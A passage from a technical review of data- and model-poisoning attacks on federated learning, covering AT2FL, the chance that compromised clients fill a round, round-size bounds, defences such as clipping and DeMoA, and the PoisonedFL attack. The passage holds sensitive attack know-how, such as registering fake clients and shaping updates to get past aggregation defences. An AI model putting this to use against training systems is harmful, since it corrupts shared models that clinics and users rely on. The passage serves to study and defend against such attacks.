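The simplest defence against an indirect attack is to cut the connections, which makes $M(t,s)$ zero for every pair of different clients. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, separate models had an error rate of 1.34% on the motion data, compared with 0.46% for connected ones, so this defence would nearly triple the error. Raising $\lambda_2$ weakens the connections without removing them. In the earlier example with entries of −0.5 between the clients, raising $\lambda_2$ from one to three times $\lambda_1$ reduces $M(t,s)$ from 0.25 to about 0.04, but it also reduces what the clients can learn from each other. Neither measure prevents a direct attack.

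The median, Krum and similar aggregation rules cannot be applied directly here, because they rely on agreement among clients, and honest clients are supposed to have different models. *Byzantine Resilient Distributed Multi-Task Learning* (Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos, 2020) proposes an alternative for networks in which clients exchange models with their neighbours. Each client tests its neighbours' models on its own data, discards those with a higher loss than its own model, and averages the rest with its own, using weights inversely proportional to loss. For example, if a client's own model has a loss of 0.25 and its two neighbours' models have losses of 0.20 and 0.50, it discards the second neighbour's model and gives its own a weight of 0.44 and the first neighbour's a weight of 0.56.

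For strongly convex problems, a client that follows this rule provably does no worse, in expected loss, than if it had trained alone, even if all its neighbours are compromised. Measuring similarity by the distance between models does not offer this protection, because a compromised client can send a model close to the one its neighbour is trying to learn, gain a large weight, and then gradually pull the neighbour's model away from that target.

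The amount of calculation grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours, but each client has to receive all of its neighbours' models, whereas MOCHA sends each client only its own model. The filter also discards honest models that perform worse than the client's own. It depends on clean local data, because in a direct attack the client would judge its neighbours' models by their performance on a dataset that contains the poison.

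Zhao and colleagues found that the tasks under attack in their experiments were always strongly correlated, which offers another possible starting point for a defence. A server that tracks $\Omega$ could treat an unusually close group of clients as a warning. But genuinely similar clients also form close groups, and they benefit most from sharing information, so separating them on suspicion would often harm honest clients.

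## How much damage did AT2FL do, and what was left untested?

When the attacker poisoned the targets' own data, AT2FL multiplied their error by 2.4 to 11. When the attacker could poison only other clients, the effect was much smaller and, on most datasets, hard to distinguish from chance. Sun and colleagues used linear models, with no defences and no late or absent clients.

### The experiments

Sun and colleagues used four datasets. The first was a collection of endoscopy images from 1,063 volunteers, about half of whom had lesions such as ulcers or cancer. The researchers divided the lesion images by disease among six simulated clinics, and each clinic's model had to tell healthy images from diseased ones. The second was motion data from the phones of 30 people, which the models used to recognise whether the person was sitting. The third contained 14,820 radar readings of either landmines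 or harmless clutter, taken from 29 regions. The fourth contained 5,875 medical observations of 42 people with Parkinson's disease, from which the models predicted two symptom scores, "motor" and "total".

Half of the clients, chosen at random, were the targets. Each attack compromised as many clients as there were targets. In the hybrid attack, these included half of the targets on average. Each compromised client received false examples equal to 20% of its clean data, so one in six of its training examples was false. For comparison, Sun and colleagues injected the same number of randomly chosen examples.

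The table gives averages over ten runs, with the result for random poison in brackets. The first three rows are error rates, and the Parkinson's rows are root mean squared errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake in points on the symptom scale.

| Dataset (clients) | No attack | Direct | Hybrid | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy (6) | 6.9% | 28.6% (7.7%) | 16.2% (7.2%) | 7.3% (6.9%) |
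| Activity (30) | 2.6% | 29.4% (3.3%) | 17.8% (3.2%) | 3.4% (2.9%) |
| Landmines (29) | 5.7% | 13.6% (6.0%) | 9.6% (5.8%) | 7.4% (5.7%) |
| Parkinson's, total (42) | 6.3 | 44.9 (13.7) | 22.0 (11.1) | 7.8 (6.6) |
| Parkinson's, motor (42) | 4.1 | 33.0 (11.5) | 17.0 (9.4) | 6.9 (5.0) |

The direct attack left the activity models wrong 29.4% of the time. A model that always predicts "not sitting" would be wrong only about 17% of the time, assuming sitting and the other five activities in the data are about equally common. The endoscopy models still did better than guessing, which would give an error of 50%.

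On the three classification datasets, random poison did little harm. On the activity data, it raised the error by 0.7 percentage points in the direct attack, compared with 26.8 for optimised poison. But on the Parkinson's data, random poison more than doubled the error. The loss function is a likely reason. The hinge loss used for classification stops an example's dual variable from exceeding 1 in size, but the squared error used for the Parkinson's data sets no limit, so a wildly wrong example can have a very large effect on the models. A loss that limits the influence of each example would probably reduce this damage, but the models would learn less from patients whose true scores are unusual.

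The comparison with random poison may overstate AT2FL's advantage. The paper does not give the limit $r$ on the length of an injected example or explain how the random examples were drawn. With a step size of 100, the optimised examples probably reached length $r$. If the random ones were shorter, some of the difference comes from their length rather than the lack of optimisation. Random examples of length $r$ would have been a better baseline.

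The clean models were also surprisingly poor. Their 2.6% error on the activity data is about twice what Smith and colleagues reported for models with no connections, on what appears to be the same data. The two studies may have split the training and test data differently. Sun and colleagues also used the same regularisation settings for every dataset, and these may have suited the activity data badly. They did not train models without connections for comparison, so an operator cannot determine from their results how much accuracy the connections added, or whether it was worth the risk of an indirect attack.

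### Why poison spread poorly between clients

Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of the indirect attack to weak relationships between clients in the learned matrix $\Omega$. The indirect attack raised the error by 1.7 points in the landmine data, where the compromised clients and the targets were closely related. It raised the error by 0.4 points in the endoscopy data, where the relationships were weak and each clinic could train a good model without help.

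This explanation fits the way the attack works, but the evidence for it is weak. The 0.4-point increase on the endoscopy data is smaller than the standard error of either average (0.5 without an attack and 0.6 with one). The 0.9-point increase on the activity data is about as large as the combined uncertainty. The indirect attack clearly exceeds both the clean result and random poison only on the landmine data. The differences would be more reliable than they appear here if each run compared clean and poisoned models on the same clients, but the paper gives only the averages.

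The Parkinson's results do not fit the explanation well. Sun and colleagues describe the relationships between these patients as weak, yet the indirect attack raised the motor error by 66% and the landmine error by 31%. The 66% figure is uncertain too, but if it is real, the amount of data per client may matter as much as how closely the clients are related. Each patient contributed about 140 observations, each landmine region about 510, and each clinic about 3,260. A client with little data relies more on the others, which would make it more vulnerable to them.

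The hybrid results also suggest that the effects of poisoning spread little between clients. The attacker controlled about half of the targets in an average run. If the attack harmed only those targets, the error should be midway between the clean and direct results. For the three classification datasets, the midpoints are 17.7%, 16.0% and 9.7%, and the measured errors were 16.2%, 17.8% and 9.6%.

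Zhao and colleagues had reported that both direct and indirect attacks did significant damage in their earlier, non-federated work. Sun and colleagues conclude that a federated system is also very sensitive to both. Their results support this for direct attacks, but for indirect attacks only the result on the landmine data is convincing.

### More poison and larger steps

In a second set of tests, the injected data ranged from 0 to 40% of the clean data. More poison generally did more damage, and the direct attack was always stronger than the indirect one. On one dataset, apparently the endoscopy data, the error peaked at 10% and then fell slightly. Sun and colleagues point out that the attack maximises the loss on the targets' training data, while the reported error comes from separate test data, so the two need not rise together. An attacker may need only half the poison used in the main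 experiments, and a limit on the number of new examples would have to be strict to help, which would also slow down honest clients that collect a lot of data.

Sun and colleagues then varied the step size from 0.01 to 1,000 on the activity and landmine data, and measured the error after 20 iterations. Small steps did little damage, and larger steps did more until the effect levelled off. They interpret this levelling off as convergence to a local optimum. A simpler possibility is that the false examples had reached the edge of the permitted ball. The small steps may also have needed more than 20 iterations. Separating these explanations would require running the small steps for longer and reporting how many examples ended at the edge.

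In a final test on the endoscopy and activity data, the attack converged after a few iterations, but the paper does not report how long an iteration took.

### The missing tests of systems-awareness

The claim that AT2FL is "systems-aware" is based on its design, since no experiment tests it. The experiments include no stragglers, dropouts or rounds in which only some clients took part. The results also omit running times, message counts and any comparison with an attack that ignores system limits. Smith and colleagues had already tested MOCHA with slow networks and missing clients, so the attack could have been tested in a similar way.

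The experiments also involved too little data to strain a network much. If each of the 30 clients in the activity data sends one number per feature in each iteration, 20 iterations require 30 × 561 × 20, or about 337,000 numbers, which is little more than a megabyte. A single update of ResNet-18, a fairly small neural network for images, contains about 11 million numbers. Even an attack that used communication wastefully might have been practical on these linear models, so success on them is little evidence that an attack would work when training requires much more communication.

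The AT2FL paper does not describe a test in which the victims train from scratch on the final version of the poisoned data. In its experiments, the final models had also trained on many earlier versions. An attacker who prepares the poisoned data in advance and plants it once would need the final version to work on its own.

The attacker in these tests was also very strong, controlling half of the clients in all three attacks. The experiments used between 6 and 42 clients, all contributing from start to finish, so the setup resembles a group of hospitals more than a network of phones.

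The results don't include tests against any defence either. One option could be a filter on each client that discards examples unlike the rest of its data, since AT2FL does nothing to make injected examples resemble real ones. The filter would also discard genuine but unusual examples, which in endoscopy could be the rare lesions that a clinic most wants to find.

Sun and colleagues call the attack ATFL in the version they published in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal* in 2021. In the abstract, they extend the motivation to Internet of Things devices and repeat the claim of systems-awareness. The abstract does not mention defences or experiments with late or absent clients.

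### A later version for neural networks

Wang's thesis at the University of Zurich adapted AT2FL to neural networks and tested the new version with six clients. Each client's network had a shared part, which extracted features from images, and a private part for the client's own task. Three clients worked on one task and three on another. Clients with the same task averaged their shared parts, and a further step combined the two groups while limiting conflicts between the tasks.

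In one experiment, three clients classified the animals in CIFAR-10 and the other three classified its vehicles. In another, which used the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, three clients recognised facial attributes such as smiling and three located points on the face. Wang compromised one client in each experiment and trained for 15 rounds.

This attack has little in common with the original. The compromised client shifts every pixel of its own images slightly in the direction that raises its own loss, then trains on the altered images with their original labels. The attack has no separate targets, no relationship matrix and no false examples that improve from one iteration to the next. Training on such images with correct labels is a standard way to make a model more robust against manipulated inputs, so severe damage would be surprising. The thesis describes AT2FL as maximising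 harm over many future rounds, but the gradient in the 2020 paper is based only on the targets' current loss.

The table compares this version with three simpler attacks from the thesis. "Scaled boost" multiplies the client's update by five. The figures are relative changes in the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct and the share of true cases it finds. "Peers" are the two honest clients with the same task.

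| Attack | CIFAR-10, compromised client | CIFAR-10, peers | CelebA, compromised client | CelebA, peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | −93% | about 0 | −76% | about 0 |
| Sign flipping | −14% | −9% | −11% | −8% |
| Scaled boost | −77% | −7% | −45% | −12% |
| AT2FL (Wang's version) | −12% | +5% | −7% | 2%, direction not given |

Measured by F1 score, AT2FL was the weakest of the thesis's three model-poisoning attacks on both datasets, although Wang calls it the most disruptive. The other two were sign flipping and scaled boost. AT2FL exceeded sign flipping on one measure, the compromised client's loss on CIFAR-10, which rose by 46% under AT2FL and 40% under sign flipping. Random label flipping, which requires no optimisation, did far more harm to the compromised client.

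Wang's ranking uses a weakened version of AT2FL because a stronger version could not finish. With the coefficients from the original paper, training broke down within a few rounds because the network's parameters became invalid numbers. Wang therefore limited the attack to eight batches of images and very small changes. A breakdown stops everyone's training, but an operator would notice it immediately. Scaled boost also caused a breakdown when its factor was eight or ten.

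The peers' apparent benefit, an average drop of 18% in their loss on CIFAR-10, is probably noise or, as Wang suggests, a side effect of the safeguards that kept training stable. In the label-flipping experiment, the loss of an honest client with a different task fell by 22%, although that attack had no obvious way to help the client. Wang gives one figure per client without a margin of error, so small differences between the attacks mean little.

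This version of AT2FL did little damage to clients with the other task, which Wang attributes to the system's design. Wang did not compare the design with plain averaging across all six clients, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from the step that combines the two groups. That step also creates a new weakness. When Wang let an attacker double its output, the F1 scores of the animal classifiers fell by about 26% and those of the vehicle classifiers by about 20%.

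## What changes when only a few devices take part in each round?

In the AT2FL experiments, every compromised client took part in every round. In cross-device training, the attacker is absent from many rounds. But the few clients selected for a round can, by chance, include more compromised clients than the aggregation rule tolerates, even if compromised clients are a small minority overall.

### How many compromised clients a round contains

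Suppose that $B$ of $N$ clients are compromised and the server draws $n$ different clients, with every possible group equally likely. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ such groups. A group with exactly $k$ compromised clients combines $k$ of the $B$ compromised clients with $n-k$ of the $N-B$ honest ones. The number $X$ of compromised clients in the round therefore follows the hypergeometric distribution:

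$$\Pr(X=k)=\frac{\binom{B}{k}\binom{N-B}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The average of $X$ is $nq$, where $q=B/N$. If $n$ is much smaller than $N$, each draw barely changes the pool, so the chance of selecting at least one compromised client is close to $1-(1-q)^n$.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated a system with 34,000 clients, 50 of which take part in each round. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit on the share of compromised clients in data poisoning, and 0.01% in model poisoning. At those limits, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised client is 4.9% for data poisoning and 0.5% for model poisoning. Over 500 rounds, a data poisoner would take part in about 24 rounds and a model poisoner in two or three. There is an 8% chance that the model poisoner would never take part.

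The number of compromised clients an attacker needs in a round depends on the aggregation rule. One is enough to control a plain average if nothing caps the size of its update, but controlling a median takes about half of the clients in the round. The table shows the probability that a round reaches each threshold when 10% of a very large population is compromised.

| Clients per round | At least one compromised | Half or more compromised | Half or more, at least once in 500 rounds |
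|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.16% | 56% |
| 26 | 94% | 0.00003% | 0.01% |

When more clients take part in each round, attackers are more likely to be among them but much less likely to make up at least half. Even a small chance per round adds up over a long training run. With ten clients per round, attackers make up at least half in only one round out of 600 on average, but they are more likely than not to do so at some point in 500 rounds.

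### Two estimates of what an attacker needs

Chen and colleagues object to assuming a fixed number of attackers per round, and they support the objection with two calculations. In the first, the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, and an attacker has to compromise 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four of the clients drawn in a round are compromised.

The figure of 71 fits the binomial distribution, which treats the ten draws as independent, so the same client could be drawn twice. The hypergeometric distribution gives 69, since the probability is 99.1% with 69 compromised clients and 98.9% with 68.

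This correction is small, but the 99% requirement matters a lot. An attacker who controls 40 clients gets at least four of them into 63% of rounds, which may be enough if the attack doesn't have to succeed every time. With 10 compromised clients, that falls to 0.8%. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that an attacker with few clients can't realistically have four in ten every round, but a patient attacker needs fewer than 71.

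Their other calculation is for an attack that lasts five rounds. If the server draws 10% of the clients each round, they put the chance of such an attack at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call it almost impossible. But that is the chance that one given client takes part in five given rounds. An attacker with several clients needs only any one of them to be drawn in each round. With 10 compromised clients out of 100, at least one takes part in 67% of rounds, and the chance that this happens in all five rounds is about 13%. Over 500 rounds, the attacker is practically certain to have a client in five consecutive rounds at some point.

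The conclusion does hold in a large cross-device system. With 34,000 clients, 0.1% of them compromised and 50 selected per round, the chance that at least one compromised client is selected in each of five given rounds is about 0.00003%. The chance that this happens in any five consecutive rounds out of 500 is still only about 0.01%. Whether an attacker can count on taking part in several rounds in a row thus depends on the average number of compromised clients per round, $nq$, which is 1 in the example with 100 clients and 0.05 in the large system.

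### How large a round must be

The server can sample enough clients per round, $n$, that compromised clients almost never make up half of them. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how many clients this takes. They studied FedRo, a version of federated averaging that replaces the average with a robust aggregation rule. The rule tolerates up to $f$ compromised clients per round, where $f < n/2$. If even one round contains more than $f$, the attacker can control its result, and the guarantee for the whole training run no longer holds.

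Their calculation starts from a known bound on the hypergeometric distribution:

$$\Pr(X\ge f)\le e^{-n\,D(f/n,\,q)},\qquad D(a,q)=a\ln\frac{a}{q}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the share $a$ in the sample is from the share $q$ in the population. The chance of a bad round somewhere in $T$ rounds is at most $T$ times the chance in one round. If the operator accepts a total risk of $\varepsilon$, it is enough that

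$$n\ge\frac{\ln(T/\varepsilon)}{D(f/n,\,q)}$$

or that the server simply uses all clients. Since $n$ appears on both sides, Allouah and colleagues also derive a minimum that the operator can calculate directly:

$$n_{\min}=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(4T/\varepsilon)}{D(1/2,\,q)}\right\rceil+2$$

For 10% compromised clients, 500 rounds and 99% confidence, $\ln(4\times500/0.01)$ is 12.21, and $D(1/2,\,0.1)$ is 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.511. Dividing the first by the second gives 23.9, which rounds up to 24, and adding 2 gives 26 clients per round.

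The total number of clients does not appear in this formula, so 26 clients per round are enough whether there are 150 clients in total or a billion, as long as no more than 10% are compromised. The number of rounds matters little because it enters through a logarithm. Tripling it to 1,500 raises the minimum from 26 clients per round to 29. The share of compromised clients matters far more, and the operator has to guess it.

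The formula also gives larger rounds than necessary. In a system of 150 clients with 15 compromised, calculating with the exact distribution shows that sampling 15 clients per round keeps the attacker below half in all 500 rounds with a probability of 99.7%. Allouah and colleagues prove that no method relying on uniform sampling can work with much smaller rounds, but their result involves a large constant, so with 10% of clients compromised it rules out only rounds of one or two clients.

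### The error that remains

Even if the attacker never reaches half, FedRo does not converge to the model that honest clients would have learned on their own. Allouah and colleagues measure the error by the squared length of the gradient, which is zero when no small change to the model can improve it. With a good aggregation rule, part of the bound on this error is proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\right)$$

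and does not shrink however long training lasts. Here $\sigma^2$ is the random noise in each client's gradients, $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest clients' data differ, and $K$ is the number of training steps that a client takes before sending its update.

Small rounds increase the fraction of compromised clients, $f/n$, that the server's rule must tolerate. In a round of 26 clients, an average of 2.6 are compromised, but the server has to set its rule to tolerate 11, or 42%, to cover rounds that happen to include many more than average. This raises the lower limit on worst-case error given by Bareilles and colleagues, $f/(n-2f)$, from 0.125 with all 150 clients to 2.75 with 26.

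Larger rounds let the operator choose an $f/n$ closer to the true share $q$. Allouah and colleagues derive another round size above which $f/n$ is at most a constant multiple of $q$, so that adding clients no longer improves the order of magnitude of the bound:

$$n_{\text{opt}}=\left\lceil\max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2-q)^2},\,\frac{3}{q}\right\}\ln\frac{4T}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil+2$$

The table gives both sizes for 500 rounds and 99% confidence. If a size exceeds the total number of clients, the server uses every client.

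| Share compromised | Minimum round size | Size for near-optimal error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 36,621 |
| 1% | 10 | 3,664 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 40% | 601 | 1,223 |

The values at the top of the last column are large because a very small share is hard to estimate. The share of compromised clients in a round is reliably close to 0.1% only when the round includes dozens of them. Operators need not worry much about this, because the error is already small when attackers are so rare.

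More local steps reduce the noise term because each update averages $K$ noisy gradients, which makes it harder for an attacker to disguise malicious updates as noise. They do not reduce $\zeta^2$, the difference between clients' data. The step size also has to shrink in proportion to $1/K$, or the clients' models drift apart. In tests with $K$ between 5 and 35, more steps improved accuracy under the stronger attacks, but they require more computation on every phone.

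Allouah and colleagues tested the minimum round size on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 30 of 150 clients compromised. Over 500 rounds, FedRo failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula gives a minimum of 57, but the exact distribution of compromised clients per round fits the result well. With 30 clients per round, the attacker has a 1.3% chance of controlling half or more of a round's clients at least once in 500 rounds. With 20 clients, the chance is 43%. For systems with 15 of 150 clients compromised, they used the calculated round sizes, 26 on FEMNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10, and ran four attacks, including Little Is Enough.

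Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, object that FedRo leaves clients' updates noisy, so the Little Is Enough attack can hide a small shift in every round, and these shifts accumulate. The usual remedy is momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. Allouah and colleagues had considered such methods impractical for federated learning, because a phone that takes part only a few times has no recent gradients to average. Both points seem right, so large cross-device systems can't use this remedy unless the server can make up for the missing gradients.

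### Why round size hardly matters when attackers are rare

Shejwalkar and colleagues appear to contradict this analysis. They varied the number of clients per round and found no noticeable effect on the damage attacks caused, except for model poisoning against plain averaging.

The two findings apply to different situations. In this test, Shejwalkar and colleagues compromised 1% of the clients. For that share, the formula above gives a minimum of 10 clients per round, and their standard rounds had 25 or 50. An attacker with 1% of all clients has practically no chance of controlling half of a round of 25, so adding more clients barely reduces the risk.

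The compromised clients' expected share of the result stays at $q$ regardless of how many clients take part in a round. Doubling the number of clients doubles the expected number of compromised ones but halves the weight of each. If the server limits the size of updates, the damage depends mainly on this share.

If the server averages updates without limiting their size, a single compromised client is enough to corrupt the average. When 1% of clients are compromised, a round of 25 includes at least one of them 22% of the time and a round of 50 does so 39% of the time, so larger rounds help the attacker. Bounding the norm of each update removes this problem with little extra computation.

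An operator who expects very few compromised clients can choose the round size for other reasons, such as speed or cost, as long as updates have a size limit and rounds do not become tiny.

### Rounds with very few participants

A round can have fewer clients than planned because phones lose their connection or satellites pass out of range. In *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, Maric and Abbas (2026) model rounds whose size varies by chance, with every client taking part independently and with the same probability. They call a round "exposed" if the share of compromised clients in it reaches the limit that the aggregation rule tolerates.

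In the main example, 30 of 200 clients (15%) are compromised, which is less than half the limit of 33%. But at a participation rate of 2%, a round has only four participants on average, and the compromised share exceeds the limit in 21.1% of rounds with any participants. If rounds are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in ten such rounds is 91%.

Exposure does not rise steadily as rounds shrink. The hypergeometric distribution gives these probabilities for the same 200 clients:

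| Participants | Compromised clients needed | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 27.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 38.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 10.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 16.3% |
| 6 | 2 | 22.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 7.0% |
| 8 | 3 | 10.1% |

With three participants, one compromised client makes up a third of the round. With four, the attacker needs two to make up at least a third, so the risk falls sharply. The risk then rises as more participants are added, until the attacker needs three.

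The overall risk peaks for a similar reason. As the participation rate falls, the risk rises from 16.0% at a rate of 3% to 21.1% at 2% and 23.7% at 1%, then drops to 16.3% at 0.1%. At such low rates, almost every round that takes place has a single participant, who is compromised 15% of the time. Maric and Abbas also give about 21% for a rate of 3%, but their formula yields 16%.

An exposed round is not necessarily poisoned. If one of three clients is compromised and the server uses the median, each parameter still ends up between the two honest values. With a limit of one half, which suits the median better, the risk for three participants falls from 38.8% to 5.9%. The calculation also assumes that compromised clients are no more likely to take part than honest ones, but an attacker may be able to make them take part more often.

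Maric and Abbas also simulated training with the median while the compromised clients reversed the sign of their updates. After 300 rounds, the squared distance from the correct parameters was below 0.001 at 30% participation, but about 0.01 at 3%. They attribute the difference to exposed rounds, but rounds with a tenth as many clients would have about ten times as much random noise even without an attacker. They describe no run without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the error came from poisoning.

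### Defences and their price

The simplest protection is a minimum round size, where the server discards any round with too few participants. Maric and Abbas tested a minimum of eight at 3% participation and report that it eliminated the poisoning. But it slowed training, because about 75% of the rounds in this setting have fewer than eight participants.

The protection is also weaker than they suggest. With their limit of 0.33, about 10% of the rounds that pass the filter are still exposed, compared with 16% of rounds without the filter. A minimum round size of eight is a poor choice for this limit, since a round of seven is safer. The formula by Allouah and colleagues, which keeps the attacker below half, gives a minimum of 37 for 15% compromised clients and 300 rounds, but a round that large would almost never occur at 3% participation.

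**Buffering** avoids the waste by having the server keep the updates from small rounds and change the model only when it has collected enough. In the simulation by Maric and Abbas, this kept early training about as fast as with no defence and avoided the later errors. In their setting, the server usually collects eight updates in two rounds, but it would need about six rounds to collect 37, and the model would not change until then. The server must also recognise clients that report more than once while it waits, or a single compromised client could fill several places in the buffer.

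**Clipping** limits the damage a bad round can do rather than trying to prevent bad rounds. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in which clients usually send only the change in their gradient since the previous model. The server clips, or shortens, every change that exceeds a limit, uses a robust rule to combine the changes, and adds the result to its running estimate of the gradient.

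The limit is proportional to the distance the model moved in its last step. If the loss is smooth, an honest gradient changes little over a short distance, so most honest messages can pass with little or no shortening. If the limit is ten times the distance, a compromised client can contribute a change of length at most 1 after a step of length 0.1, and at most 0.01 later in training, when a step has length 0.001. Even if every client in the round is compromised, the estimate can move only by a fixed multiple of this limit.

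Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method with 20 clients, 5 of them compromised, and with 4 clients taking part in each round. The attacker has a majority in 3.2% of rounds. In the attack they designed, the compromised clients behave honestly until they have a majority, and then push the model back to its starting point. A simple classifier converged to the correct solution with clipping but made no lasting progress without it. All clients had the same data, which is the easiest case for a defence. In a further test on handwritten digits, where the clients' data differed, the robust rules also failed against this attack when used without clipping. That test used a version of the method with momentum, for which there is no proof.

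The method has several drawbacks. The server must occasionally run a larger round in which clients calculate a gradient on all their data. To guarantee that the attacker controls no more than a tolerated share $\delta$ of the clients in this round, the server must include at least $B/\delta$ clients. With a million phones, 1% of them compromised and $\delta=0.4$, that is 25,000 phones in one round. The theory also requires smaller training steps than it does with full participation. And if large rounds have a probability of one in a hundred, the bound on the permanent error grows a hundredfold, which Allouah and colleagues consider the method's main weakness. Clipping can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Otsuka and colleagues, who propose a competing method, compared four methods without any compromised clients, and the momentum version of clipping had the lowest accuracy.

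The proposed method, **DeMoA**, keeps absent clients in the calculation. The server stores the latest momentum from every client and applies the aggregation rule to all of these vectors in each round, old and new. If 20% of all clients are compromised, 20% of the vectors come from compromised clients in every round, regardless of who took part. The server shrinks the stored vectors slightly each round so that old information counts for less.

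Otsuka and colleagues tested DeMoA on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them compromised, and a participation rate of 10%. An average round had only 2.5 clients, and compromised clients form a majority in about 7% of such rounds. Federated averaging with a robust rule collapsed in the first pass through the data. DeMoA reached the highest accuracy in most settings but performed poorly with some aggregation rules.

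DeMoA requires no additional messages, but the server needs a lot of memory because it stores a vector for each client. One vector for ResNet-18 takes about 44 megabytes, so a million phones would require 44 terabytes. The server must also know which client sent which vector, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. The proof assumes that every client takes part in the first round, which is feasible for hospitals but not for phones. The proof also covers far fewer attackers than the experiments do. In an example from Otsuka and colleagues, the guarantee at 10% participation holds only if fewer than 0.2% of clients are compromised, about a hundredth of the share in their tests.

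Storing old vectors may also give attackers a new opening, because a poisoned vector stays in the server's memory after the client that sent it has left. The proof, which is narrow in scope, allows for attackers who exploit this. Otsuka and colleagues tested an attack in which compromised clients copy an honest one, but left attacks designed to target the stored vectors for future work.

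## How can an attack be planned over many rounds?

An attacker who takes part in only some rounds has to plan for the others, when honest clients keep training the model and can undo the damage. The update that does the most harm in one round may therefore have little effect on the final model.

### One round or the whole of training

An attacker who plans over many rounds tries to maximise $\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{victim}}(w_T)]$, the expected loss of the model after the last round. Attacks that optimise each round separately, such as the one by Shejwalkar and colleagues, do not account for the direction of earlier false updates or the honest training that follows.

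The direction of an attack matters as well as its strength. For example, a strong attack moves the model by 1.0 in each round that the attacker attends, while a weak one moves it by only 0.2 but always in the same direction. If the strong attack alternates between two opposite directions, the model returns to its starting point after every second attended round. If its directions are random, the moves only partly cancel, and the model's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of attended rounds.

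| Rounds attended | Strong, alternating | Strong, random directions | Weak, constant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 24 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 200.0 |

The weak attack needs about 25 rounds to catch up with random directions. In the large system that Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated, a data poisoner takes part in roughly that many of the 500 rounds.

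How often the attacker participates matters even more when honest training partly undoes the attack. Suppose honest training removes 1% of the displacement in every round. If the attacker participates in every round, the weak constant-direction attack keeps the model at a distance of 20, and the strong random-direction attack keeps it at about 7. If the attacker participates in a random 5% of rounds, the distances are about 1.0 and 1.6, so the random attack moves the model farther. A constant direction therefore helps most when the attacker participates in nearly every round.

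In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured how much existing attacks cancel themselves out across rounds. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with the trimmed mean and calculated the share of entries in each false update that changed sign from one round to the next. A rate of 50% would mean that the signs in one round were unrelated to those in the last. For MPAF, an attack that pushes the model towards a random model chosen in advance, the rate was always above 35%. For the Fang attack, which optimises every round separately, it stayed around 10% for nearly 1,000 rounds, while the model's error was high. The rate later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

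### PoisonedFL and the constant direction

Xie and colleagues built their own attack, PoisonedFL, around this finding. Before the attack starts, the attacker draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for every parameter of the model. These signs form a vector $s$ that never changes. The aim is to move the model as far as possible in the direction they describe:

$$\max\;\|w_T-w_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{sign}(w_T-w_0)=s$$

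This objective does not include the loss. Xie and colleagues rely on the observation that a trained network does little better than guessing once its parameters have moved far enough in a random direction. The attacker therefore needs no training data or honest updates. They also don't need to control real devices, because they can simulate phones on a computer and register them as clients.

The attacker can't know future updates, so they pursue the same aim one round at a time. Every fake client sends

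$$\Delta_t=\lambda_t\,v_t\odot s$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, $v_t$ is a vector of length 1 that sets the relative size of the entries, and $\lambda_t$ sets the length of the whole update. If all entries had the same size, the update would look unlike an honest one. The attacker therefore takes the model's last change, subtracts an estimate of their own contribution, and copies the sizes of what remains.

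The length of each false update is a multiple of the length of the model's last change. The attacker checks whether the model has moved in the direction $s$ over the past 50 rounds. If it hasn't, the attacker assumes that the server is filtering out the false updates, and so makes them smaller. This check is easy to pass. About half of the parameters would match $s$ by chance, and in a model with a million parameters, a match of 50.12% is enough to rule out chance at the 1% level that Xie and colleagues use.

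The experiments tested PoisonedFL on five datasets with 1,200 honest and 240 fake clients. The table compares its error rates with those of MPAF, which also works without honest updates, on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 90% error, and on Purchase, a set of shopping records with 100 classes. Four of the defences have not been described yet. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes on a small clean dataset. FLAME groups updates by direction and discards suspicious groups. FLCert trains several models on separate groups of clients and takes a majority vote of their predictions. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent with their earlier ones.

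| Defence | CIFAR-10: none / MPAF / PoisonedFL | Purchase: none / MPAF / PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 34.2% / 90.0% / 90.0% | 8.7% / 99.2% / 99.3% |
| Norm bounding | 35.0% / 90.0% / 90.0% | 8.3% / 26.0% / 70.7% |
| Median | 34.5% / 61.0% / 90.0% | 16.7% / 37.3% / 70.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7% / 67.7% / 90.0% | 8.4% / 35.1% / 53.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8% / 34.8% / 90.0% | 11.1% / 12.1% / 73.6% |
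| FLTrust | 34.8% / 34.0% / 88.8% | 21.5% / 23.5% / 67.3% |
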